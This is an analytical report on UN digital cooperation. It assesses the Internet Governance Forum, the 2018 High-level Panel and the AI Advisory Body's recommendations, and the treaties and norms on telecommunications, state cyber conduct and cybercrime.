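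Nobody challenged the proposal to make the Forum permanent, but there was disagreement about the role of governments inside it. Some wanted a separate governmental track that could negotiate recommendations, partly as a way to finally deliver enhanced cooperation. Supporters of the existing Forum rejected this because they thought it would end the equal standing of companies and civil society. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments asked the Forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", which both sides can interpret in their own favor.

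The resolution recalls the second working group on enhanced cooperation and refers to the Tunis text, but sets up nothing new. Iran complained that this was too weak. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that governments also passed the old question of how to finance digital development to an internal task force at ITU, which is due to report in 2027, and scheduled the next full review for 2035.

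The Forum passes this report's test for a lasting institution because it has operated for twenty years and now has a permanent mandate. Its secretariat stays in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, though governments left the details of its funding to a later proposal. Payne and McDonald (2026), in *Twenty Years On*, report that the US has since withdrawn from that department and dozens of other international bodies. They expect the withdrawal to affect funding and implementation, but consider it unclear what it means for the US commitment to the review's results.

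### What the Forum has achieved

Governments designed the Forum not to produce binding commitments, and it has produced none. Its supporters point to less formal results. An essay in the LSE Media Policy Project's *Reflections on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* says that participants came to discuss government surveillance and net neutrality with a level of trust that would have been unimaginable at the first meeting. It adds that the Forum informs and inspires organisations that do have the power to decide. This is plausible, since officials, engineers and activists who meet there take ideas home, but it is hard to check. To make a convincing case, supporters would need to trace one idea from a Forum session to a decision by a regulator, company or standards body, and show that the decision would have been different without the session.

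The more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have grown up around the main one are the most likely source of lasting capacity. A national forum with its own organisers could well outlast the UN secretariat. According to the UN General Assembly, these forums now exist in a majority of member states. The 2005 working group had recommended something similar, a steering committee of governments, companies and civil society in each country.

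The total of 170, however, doesn't show how many of these forums meet regularly, who pays for them or whether any has influenced national policy. Local organisers also deserve much of the credit for them. But even if only a quarter were active and independent, that would be a larger legacy than most of the digital divide bodies left.

The most common complaint is that the forum doesn't decide anything. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, challenged its readers to find any decision for action at one five-day meeting. The only ones it could see were to keep funding the discussions and to meet again in Brazil. This criticism is a little unfair to the participants, because governments created a forum that could not bind anyone.

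But the Forum's mandate allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", and these need not be binding. Malcolm (2008), in *Appraising the Success of the Internet Governance Forum*, argued that the Forum had neither the structure nor the procedures to do this. He proposed that small groups deliberate on an issue with a moderator, in person and online. His criticism is harder to dismiss than Afnic's because he judged the Forum by what governments had asked it to do. Years later, the Observer Research Foundation's *Under the UN's Shadow* still found it "far from achieving its mandate", and blamed political manoeuvring and slow decisions.

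Others worry about who takes part. A commentator for APC thinks the range of perspectives at the Forum is too narrow. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #79 Wgig+20 Glancing Backward and Looking Forward* summarizes a session looking back on the working group. Speakers there praised the Forum for its capacity building and as a neutral place for discussion, but also asked whether it had become too insular or too controlled from the top.

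Governments responded to some of these concerns in 2025. They asked for wider participation from developing countries and told the Forum to report its results to relevant UN bodies. They also called on those bodies to take the results into account, but these measures don't oblige anyone to act on what the Forum discusses.

### Did weakness keep it alive?

Some supporters see the Forum's lack of power as an advantage. The APC commentator argues that if the Forum had a larger role in making decisions, participants would spend their time negotiating texts, which stifles real debate in many UN meetings. BTW Media's *Why the IGF was useful because it was powerless* similarly argues that the Forum can draw attention to an issue and bring people together, and that its lack of binding power was a deliberate choice in 2005.

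The same argument may explain why the Forum survived. The US could accept it in 2005 because it didn't affect American control. Twenty years later, governments that disagreed about much of the resolution all agreed to keep the Forum. They disagreed seriously about it when some of them tried to give it a track for negotiating recommendations. If the Forum had already had that power, opponents might well have resisted making it permanent too.

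Weakness can't fully explain the Forum's survival, because the Global Alliance for ICT and Development was just as powerless and had faded within six years. The Forum had two things that the Alliance lacked. Governments had written its mandate themselves and set a date for review, so they had to decide openly whether to keep it. It also had supporters among companies, engineers and civil society groups, many of whom had a strong reason to defend it because they feared that governments would take over internet policy and saw the Forum as proof that the UN could work differently. Payne and McDonald call the 2025 result on internet governance "a defensive success".

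The Forum's lack of power probably removed the main reason to close it, while its supporters gave a reason to keep it. Two bodies are too few to be confident about this. But the distinction matters for the Global Dialogue on AI, which will need someone to argue for keeping it when its mandate comes up for review.

If a forum lasts because it threatens nobody, its survival is weak evidence that it is useful. Malcolm's proposal suggests that the Forum could have attempted more within its existing mandate, without any power to compel. The 2025 dispute shows how difficult that might be, although the plan that caused it was different. It would have had governments negotiate the recommendations, whereas Malcolm wanted all the participants to deliberate.

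Permanence could give the Forum more influence. CircleID's *Why the IGF Now Sits at the Fault Line* argues that a body with continuing staff and routines gains influence even without formal power, because people start using its agendas and summaries as reference points. If that happens, some governments may become more wary of the Forum than they were when they made it permanent. Its first meeting since then opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to APC (2026).

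## What came of the 2018 High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation?

In 2019, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation outlined three possible systems for global cooperation, and nobody has built any of them. But its report started a series of UN steps that led to a technology office in the Secretariat, the Compact and the two new AI bodies. It is hard to say how much of this the panel caused. Some of the ideas were older than the panel, and others gained wide support only after ChatGPT made AI a political priority.

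### A panel without a shared plan

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the panel in July 2018. Its 20 members served in their personal capacity, and the co-chairs were Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Guterres gave them nine months to produce "actionable recommendations" that respected existing UN structures. Donors including China, Norway, Switzerland and the Ford Foundation paid for the work.

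The panel met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Helsinki, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Members and staff reported contact with more than 4,000 people from 104 states. About 39% of the core participants came from North America and Europe, and the members admitted some skew towards male and Western voices.

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), the panel's report, made five groups of recommendations. The panel called for affordable access to digital networks for every adult by 2030 and a shared platform for digital public goods, such as open software and data. It proposed help desks to advise governments on digital policy, a UN-wide review of how human rights law applies to new technologies, and a global commitment on digital trust and security. It also asked Guterres to consult on new arrangements for digital cooperation,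 and suggested a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" in time for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

Not every panel member supported every recommendation, and members disagreed about what the new arrangements should be. Some preferred to strengthen existing agencies, so the panel described three designs and left the choice to the consultation.

### How the three designs would have worked

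**IGF Plus** would have extended the Internet Governance Forum, which the panel thought produced too little that anyone could act on. An advisory group would choose a few policy issues each year. If someone suspected a gap in regulation, a Policy Incubator would check whether existing rules covered it. If they didn't, interested governments, companies and civil society groups would draft a proposal, pass it to bodies with the power to adopt it, and track what happened to it. A Cooperation Accelerator would connect institutions working on the same issue, and a help desk would direct governments' requests for advice to the right organisation. The plan also included a trust fund and a secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office.

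**Distributed co-governance** copied the way engineers develop the internet's technical standards. Anyone concerned with a problem could join a temporary network, which would design and publish a voluntary norm. Governments could then turn the norm into law, but the network could not enforce it. Permanent platforms would give the networks resources and facilities. A loose "network of networks" would hold an annual forum and run an exchange to help people find norms to adopt.

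The **digital commons** design treated parts of the digital world as shared resources, like the sea and outer space. UN agencies, industry groups or academic consortia would each lead work on a practical subject. A project on AI in health care, for instance, might require participants to agree on how to pool data and protect privacy. Each group would take its lessons to an annual meeting, which could issue guidance but not rules. A small UN secretariat would coordinate the work, funded by voluntary contributions and perhaps company membership fees.

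None of these designs could have bound anyone, so the disagreement was mostly about who should lead and how much the UN should organise. The 2005 working group had also declined to choose among its models for overseeing ICANN, but it reported to a summit where governments had to reach a decision within months. The 2018 panel reported to a Secretary-General who could appoint advisers and hold more consultations but could not adopt a design for governments.

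### What Guterres took up

More than 100 organisations commented on the panel's report, and eight round tables of governments, companies and civil society groups discussed it. Guterres responded in June 2020 with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation (United Nations, 2020). He reported some momentum behind IGF Plus and said that some governments were considering a national or regional trial of distributed co-governance.

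The Secretary-General backed a list of changes to the existing Forum instead of adopting either design. These included a narrower agenda, better fundraising and a high-level body that would pass the Forum's recommendations to organisations able to act on them. That body was set up in 2022 as the Forum's Leadership Panel. It took over a small part of the Policy Incubator's intended job, linking discussion to decisions, but it lacked the groups that would have drafted proposals.

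Other recommendations had mixed results. Guterres described the new Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software and data, as a direct response to a gap the panel had identified. ITU and UNDP began mapping existing training schemes, partly in place of the proposed help desks. Guterres promised only to explore with governments "whether and how" to take forward a joint statement on digital trust and security.

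Two other plans in the Roadmap mattered more later. Guterres said he would appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021 to advise UN leaders and be a first point of contact for governments and companies. He also proposed an AI advisory body made up of governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. ITU described the Envoy's office as coordinating work to set up the advisory body, but Guterres did not convene the body until October 2023.

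In 2021, Guterres proposed the Compact in a separate report, *Our Common Agenda*. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Who we are* presents the panel, the Roadmap, the Compact and the AI bodies as milestones in a single history. Guterres took the main steps in that history himself until 2024, when the Compact became the first step that required governments to negotiate and agree on a text.

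### The Advisory Body on AI

The High-level Advisory Body on AI differed from the 2020 plan. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served for 12 months in their personal capacity, so governments and companies were not themselves members.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* argued that existing efforts left too many countries out. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

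The panel's members decided not to recommend an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules. In their consultations, they had found that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They focused on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, but added that AI might later require stronger institutions. Their report was a "majority consensus", meaning that members broadly agreed but did not have to endorse every point.

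### What governments did with the seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (2024) released its final report on 19 September, three days before governments adopted the Compact. Souter (2024), in *Inside the Digital Society*, wrote that there was less argument at the UN than people might have expected and that a Russian-led attempt to stop the adoption "made little headway". But the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that the text became increasingly vague as negotiators sought consensus.

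Governments also left out Guterres's plan for a Digital Cooperation Forum meant to help carry out the agreement, described in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, they chose instead to build on the forums that came out of the 2003 and 2005 summits.

The Advisory Body's seven recommendations had different fates.

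The Advisory Body proposed an international scientific panel of independent experts that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports on new risks. Governments adopted the idea in the Compact, committing to create a panel with balanced geographic representation. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that negotiators in New York took several more months to settle the panel's detailed duties.

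**The policy dialogue was adopted, but it meets less often than proposed.** Members proposed two meetings a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other on risks. They also wanted governments to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The Compact includes a dialogue but doesn't set how often it meets, and the Global Dialogue now meets once a year. Its second meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

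The Advisory Body proposed an AI standards exchange to keep a register of standards, evaluate them and identify gaps. It had counted 117 AI standards from major standards organisations by mid-2024, but found that common terms such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed definitions. Governments reduced the proposal to a call for standards organisations to work together.

**The proposed capacity development network was weakened, then partly revived.** It would have linked training centres and given researchers access to computing power and data. In the Compact, governments encouraged partnerships and the use of existing UN schemes, but did not create a network. Guterres later called for one, and The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. The article describes a network for developing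 expertise and sharing knowledge, so it is unclear whether researchers will also get computing power.

Instead of creating a global fund for AI, governments asked Guterres for a study of "innovative voluntary financing options." His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), found that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and that returns in the countries with the least AI capacity were often too low to attract enough private investment. These countries would probably have to rely at first on their own revenue, aid or philanthropy.

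The United Nations' progress page for this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the item as completed because Guterres submitted that report. But UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) shows he was still asking for the fund in February 2026. He said the target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). Contributions would be voluntary, as with the Digital Solidarity Fund.

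The Advisory Body wanted a global framework for AI data, with common definitions and standards for training data, including where it came from, and model agreements for sharing it. Governments instead asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance in general, which is due to report to the General Assembly by the session that ends in September 2027. The group's task does not specifically include AI training data, so it may not address the Advisory Body's main concern.

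The Advisory Body proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. Governments adopted the idea in the Compact but widened its subject, asking for an office that would build on the Envoy's staff and coordinate all of the UN's digital work. The Assembly approved it in late December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The Envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025).

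Governments thus accepted two bodies for study and discussion, and an office that already largely existed. They were less willing to create a fund or a permanent network. Cost can't explain every choice, because a register of standards would have been fairly cheap. But the standards exchange would also have evaluated the work of independent organisations, which could make it look as if the UN was trying to supervise them.

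### Too little on common norms, or too much?

Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that had supported the Advisory Body's members, thought their final proposals were too modest. Its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) argued that the interim report had rightly stressed common norms, especially agreement on standards based on human rights. The Advisory Body's final report put more weight on cooperation and on filling gaps between existing initiatives. Global Partners Digital feared that without common norms, the new bodies could become irrelevant in a crowded field.

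Kerry (2024), writing about a leaked draft in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, had almost the opposite concern. He objected to a UN "superstructure" over work that smaller groups of countries were already doing faster, and specifically to the proposal that a UN exchange should evaluate standards. He thought the UN should focus on helping poorer countries gain access to AI.

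Global Partners Digital has a good point about the report's substance. A dialogue lets governments compare their rules, but it does not give them a procedure for resolving conflicts between those rules. The Advisory Body essentially answered that governments would not accept much more. That seems right, since governments turned the standards exchange, one of the proposals closest to coordinating norms, into an appeal.

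Still, a panel of independent experts does not have to limit itself to what governments will accept that year. This one could have explained which common norms AI needed most and who should develop them, even if governments would probably refuse at first. Governments dropped the exchange Kerry disliked, but he did not get quite what he wanted either, because they also declined to create the fund that could have paid for wider access.

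### Did the 2018 panel fail, or succeed slowly?

The panel arguably failed. Guterres asked for actionable recommendations, but the members could not agree on a single system, and no government or UN body built any of the three they described. The Roadmap also showed little progress on the proposed statement on digital trust and security.

This judgement is a little harsh, because the panel formally recommended a consultation, not a particular design. It also proposed the Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation, which was compatible with all three designs, much as the internet forum had been with every oversight model in 2005. The Compact closely resembles that commitment, since it sets out shared objectives and principles for digital cooperation, although it came four years later than the panel had suggested.

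Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, however. The links between the panel and what followed vary a good deal in strength:

| Later step | Evidence for the panel's influence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Envoy on Technology | The panel suggested tasks for an Envoy, and Guterres announced the post in his reply | A UN strategy from September 2018 had already mentioned the idea |
| Forum's Leadership Panel | The idea emerged from discussions of the panel's three designs | Critics had been asking for a more effective Forum for years |
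| Advisory Body on AI | Guterres proposed it in the Roadmap | The panel had not recommended such a body, and Guterres convened it only after ChatGPT's success |
| The Compact | It resembles the panel's Global Commitment | Governments were due to review the earlier summits' results in 2025 anyway |
| Scientific Panel | It came through the Advisory Body and the Compact | Canada and France had already announced an international panel on AI by 2019 |

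The strongest link is between the Envoy and the new Office, because the Office took over the Envoy's activities and resources. The panel's report gave Guterres a reason to create the Envoy post, although the idea did not originate with the panel. Without the Envoy's office, the UN would have had fewer people to prepare the Compact and support the AI bodies, and might have left the work to ITU or UNESCO.

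The AI bodies are harder to credit to the panel. By mid-2024, the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe were all working on AI, several countries had founded AI safety institutes, and an expert group appointed by the UK had published an initial scientific report on advanced AI. The United States and China had each led a General Assembly resolution on AI that year. Developing countries outside the smaller groups also had good reason to want a UN forum. Even without the 2018 panel, the UN would probably have created an AI dialogue by the late 2020s, though perhaps in a different form.

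The Advisory Body's influence on the Compact is also uncertain. *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), a government contact's entry in the OECD's AI policy database, says the seven recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. The final report came too late to provide much. The interim report, the leaked draft and members' regular meetings with governments could have influenced the Compact, but a draft of the Compact with its own AI proposals was already circulating in July 2024.

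The Advisory Body wanted the dialogue to take place "on the margins of existing meetings", and the Compact has very similar wording. Two groups would be unlikely to choose such a specific arrangement independently, but the similarity doesn't show that the Compact took it from the Advisory Body. The Advisory Body may have copied it from a draft of the Compact, or both may have taken it from UN officials who worked on the two texts.

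Dated drafts could settle some of these questions. A proposal that appeared in the panel's or the Advisory Body's work before it appeared in governments' texts would be decent evidence of influence, especially if it included unusual details rather than just a popular idea such as a scientific panel. Stronger evidence would be a government that opposed a proposal before the report and supported it afterwards, with officials who could explain why. For the Envoy, the key evidence would be internal papers showing whether Guterres had decided to create the post before the panel finished.

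Even if such evidence favoured the panel, most of its influence would count as uptake by later bodies, not yet as lasting success. The Office opened in 2025, so it cannot pass the ten-year test until 2035 unless governments make it permanent first. There is also no clear example yet of a country that gained equipment, money or skills because of the panel. The proposed AI fund could provide one, but only if it receives funding.

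## When have UN digital talks produced binding rules or agreed norms?

The UN digital talks covered here have produced two treaties and one set of agreed norms, and diplomats acting for their governments negotiated all of them. None of the expert panels produced a rule that binds a state.

Even the negotiated texts have had limited effects so far. In 2012, a telecommunications treaty split the members of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A cybercrime treaty has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. Almost all states formally support the norms on how they should behave in one another's computer networks, but states appear to have broken them several times.

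### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on cross-border telecommunications services. When governments wrote the 1988 version in Melbourne, most international traffic was phone calls carried by national monopolies, and much of the text dealt with how those operators settled payments with each other. By 2012, private companies had taken over much of the business and settled payments by contract.

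ITU members met in Dubai that December to revise the treaty. Almost 1,600 delegates came from 151 states, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*.

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. Critics of the US had wanted something similar in Tunis in 2005. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, but the final package still included new articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution encouraging governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU.

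Supporters saw spam and security as ordinary problems of running a network. The US, the UK, Australia and Canada refused to sign, and eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributed the refusal to last-minute wording that extended the treaty to the internet. Opponents also said the rules would encourage censorship, as DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported. A government required to act against spam has a reason to inspect messages. But the treaty's first article excludes content, so opponents were worried mainly about how governments might use the text, not what it required.

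Khalil (2012), who covered the conference for the news agency AFP, reported that the chairman counted 89 states that signed and 55 that did not, including some that still wanted to consult at home. ITU's list of signatories includes democracies such as Brazil, Argentina and South Korea as well as autocracies such as China, Russia and Iran.

The revised treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the others kept the 1988 version. Under the general law of treaties, states that accepted the new text apply it among themselves but use the old text in dealings with states that did not, so the states that refused lost nothing by doing so.

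It is unclear whether many companies use either version. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes two conflicting surveys. One group of members asked operators in its region and found none that used the regulations or had trouble with having two versions. Another group found that operators in its region did apply them, sometimes by citing them in contracts. The supporting documents came from European governments and a group of mostly former Soviet states, two sides that already disagreed about whether to revise the treaty. Both surveys could be right, since practice may differ by region. But calls and data kept moving between countries bound by different versions after 2015, so the split seems to have done little practical damage, and the new rules probably changed little either.

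Governments have been unable to decide what to do next with the regulations, although three ITU expert groups have held 16 meetings on them since 2017. The last group finished in January 2026 with a list of options ranging from suspending the discussion to calling another treaty conference. The former Soviet group wants a new conference even if the states that refused in 2012 stay away. The question went to ITU's top decision-making conference in Doha in November 2026, but the closing announcement did not explain how governments resolved it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

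The Dubai talks produced a revised treaty that is in force and binding for some states. It is a weak example because it does not bind many of the countries whose companies ran the internet.

### How governments agreed on eleven norms

Russia first raised the security of computer networks in the General Assembly in 1998. Its concern was partly military, since states were learning to spy on and sabotage one another through networks, and no treaty dealt specifically with this. The UN later set up six groups of governmental experts and two working groups open to every state.

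| Years | Body | States taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First expert group | 15 | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | Second expert group | 15 | Short report calling for further talks on norms |
| 2012–2013 | Third expert group | 15 | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth expert group | 25 | No agreed report |
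| 2019–2021 | Sixth expert group | 25 | More detailed guidance on the norms |
| 2019–2021 | First open-ended working group | Open to all | Report reaffirming the earlier agreements |
| 2021–2025 | Second open-ended working group | Open to all | Agreement on a permanent body |

The United States, Russia and China all had members in the group that wrote the norms in 2015. Under three of the eleven norms, states should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. The other eight are things states should do, such as help a country under attack, protect their own infrastructure, encourage people to report software flaws, or respect human rights online.

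These norms were easier to accept than a treaty because they were voluntary and left room for interpretation. The norm on infrastructure, for instance, covers only deliberate damage that already violates a state's obligations under international law, so governments that disagree about the law can still endorse the norm. Hill, a participant in the ITU expert group, later proposed adding ten of the eleven norms to the telecommunications treaty as obligations, in nearly the same words, but the group did not take up the idea.

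In 2017 the fifth group tried to go further and failed. Several Western members wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba's representative objected that this would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, concluded that governments unwilling to affirm these rules believed they were free to act without limits. The group had about the same type of members as the fourth, but the question had changed from what states should generally do to when a state may legally retaliate.

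Governments then split the talks in two. In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to all states, the US proposed another small expert group, and the General Assembly approved both. Both groups reached consensus in 2021, mostly by repeating and explaining what governments had already accepted. The open group still made some progress, because it gave all UN members a part in an agreement that 20 states had written.

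### The permanent Global Mechanism

The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The group agreed to set up what Meyer (2026) describes in *Global Cyber Security* as the first permanent UN body on international cybersecurity. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security cannot make binding rules. It holds a plenary meeting every year and has two smaller groups, one on substantive problems and the other on helping countries build up their defences. States will review it every five years, starting in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

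In March 2026, the organising session of the UN Global Mechanism ended without an agreement after Russia and Iran asked for changes to the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The chair found a solution in time for the first full session in New York in July. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at that session, as reported in NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The EU wanted to discuss how to carry out the existing norms, according to a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Mechanism's smaller groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

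Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that if governments treat consensus as unanimity, the Mechanism could face the same frustrations as the working group before it. This seems likely, because one or two states could hold up even an agenda. The Mechanism counts as a lasting institution because governments made it permanent, but they did so before its first meeting. The Internet Governance Forum became permanent only after three reviews.

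### Do states follow the norms?

The evidence on whether states follow the agreed norms is mostly discouraging. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on states to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over the attack, but Russia denies involvement. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, another cyberattack disabled satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The EU, the US and the UK blamed Russia. If these accusations are right, Russia has repeatedly broken the norm on critical infrastructure that it helped write.

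Other cases are harder to judge. The US and its allies have accused China of placing hackers inside American power, water and transport networks so they could cause damage in a future conflict. China denies this. Even if the accusation is true, the hacking may not have broken the norm on infrastructure, which covers causing damage but not preparing to cause it.

Public accusations also give a lopsided picture, because Western governments make most of them and rarely publish details of their own operations. Nor do accusations cover attacks that a government called off, so the norms may have prevented some attacks without the public knowing, for instance because officials expected allies to object. A record of an operation that a government cancelled or narrowed because of a norm would be good evidence, but governments keep such records secret.

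Governments cite the norms as a shared standard when they accuse others. The working group also set up a directory in which more than 100 states have named officials to contact during an incident. This is a modest gain, but it could matter if a mistaken accusation threatened to start a conflict. The record still fits Meyer's overall judgement that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the norms.

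### How Russia's cybercrime proposal became a UN treaty

A cybercrime treaty already existed when Russia proposed a new one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, had opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, and countries outside Europe could also join. Russia helped to prepare it but refused to sign. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports that Russia claimed one provision undermined its control over access to evidence on its territory. A former Council of Europe official has called this a misreading, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

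Russia presented its own draft cybercrime treaty at an intelligence forum in St Petersburg in 2016 and took a version to the UN the next year. Russia wanted the treaty to cover much more than attacks on computers, including speech that governments regarded as extremist or subversive. It also argued that the Budapest Convention served Western interests. In Lawfare's view, this argument appealed to many non-aligned countries that had played no part in writing the convention.

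The EU, the US and their allies opposed starting negotiations but were outvoted. A General Assembly committee approved the talks in 2019 by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions, and the full Assembly gave its approval that December. The opponents took part because a boycott would have left the drafting to Russia and its supporters.

They also had a good chance of influencing the result. The General Assembly had decided that, without consensus, negotiators would need a two-thirds majority to approve a text. Russia's side had won the first vote with a smaller share, so it needed votes from some of its opponents, who could block a treaty they disliked. Unlike in the cybersecurity groups, however, no single country had a veto.

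During the talks, Russia, China, Iran and India sought a long list of additional offences. A coalition of democratic countries was largely responsible for keeping them out, according to Just Security, another American legal publication. The treaty covers hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material, the sharing of intimate images without consent and a few related crimes. Iran forced votes on deleting some of the human rights safeguards but lost. The General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024.

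Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty, but not the one it had asked for, and the new treaty did not replace the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention, more than a dozen of which joined between December 2023 and May 2026. The UN talks may have encouraged some of them to join, though many had probably begun the process earlier.

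### The human rights dispute

The convention gives investigators a legal way to ask another country to freeze criminal proceeds or to collect and hand over electronic evidence. Parties must also be able to intercept traffic in real time, though they don't have to record everyone's communications.

Critics object mainly to how broad these powers are. States can request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one punishable by at least four years in prison, even if it doesn't involve hacking. In some countries, criticising the ruler is such a crime. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that governments put state security ahead of human rights from the start and deliberately left key definitions open. CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process* adds that the proposed treaty lacked the Budapest Convention's due process requirements.

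The EU replies that the new convention will complement Budapest. Its position has some support. Fidler (2025), in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, considers the two treaties similar in substance, though different in procedure. Budapest also requires parties to be able to intercept traffic. Under the UN text, states must apply the convention consistently with their human rights obligations, and they may refuse a request if they have good reason to think it is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

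This right to refuse should protect a dissident whose data is in Germany, because a German court can examine the request. It does much less for a dissident whose data is in a country whose government is willing to help the one pursuing them. Critics are right that the safeguards depend heavily on who applies them. But governments willing to cooperate in this way could already do so without a treaty, so the convention probably adds the most harm in countries whose governments are undecided about helping, or whose officials lack the time and training to examine requests properly.

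The convention has some means of checking on governments. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes regular reviews of how states apply it and a clause that allows some disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. But states can opt out of the court clause, and the first three to ratify did.

### Three ratifications out of forty

The UN Cybercrime Convention gained 72 signatories, including the EU, in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 by early December 2026, including Australia, Canada, the UK and two-thirds of the EU's members. Russia and China have signed, but the US has not.

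The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists three ratifications, by Qatar in February 2026 and by Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considers those articles contrary to Islamic law and its social values. Azerbaijan narrowed three other offences. Russia plans to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations, according to Meduza.

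The cybercrime convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and until then it does not count as a binding commitment by the standard used here. After the signing in Hanoi, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, thought this should not take long, given the level of support. That now looks optimistic, but it is too early to call the treaty stalled. The UN's convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications, and it entered into force almost three years after its signing in December 2000. At a similar pace, the cybercrime convention would enter into force around the middle of 2028.

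Governments are already arguing about additions to the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals for a supplementary protocol, an extra treaty that parties could choose to join. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and statements about history, along with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, the UK, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds an offence. Governments will discuss the proposals in January 2027, but the convention must have 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol.

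The rules for the parties' meetings are also unsettled. In January 2026, governments could not agree on how far civil society groups may take part. Anjum and Abdalla want states to see how the convention works before they expand it, which is sensible because nobody has used it yet. For Russia, though, a protocol is a second chance to add the offences it failed to get into the first text.

### What made agreement possible

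A narrow subject helped negotiators reach agreement. They agreed on cybercrime after dropping most of the offences involving speech, and on state conduct when they kept to general norms. In Dubai, talks to revise phone-era rules turned into an argument about who should run the internet. The same could happen to an AI treaty if governments try to settle military use, online speech and economic development in one text.

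These talks could produce rules when expert panels could not because the negotiators had the authority to commit their governments. That authority does not explain why some negotiations succeeded and others failed, since the diplomats in Dubai and in the 2017 cybersecurity group had much the same authority as those who reached agreement elsewhere.

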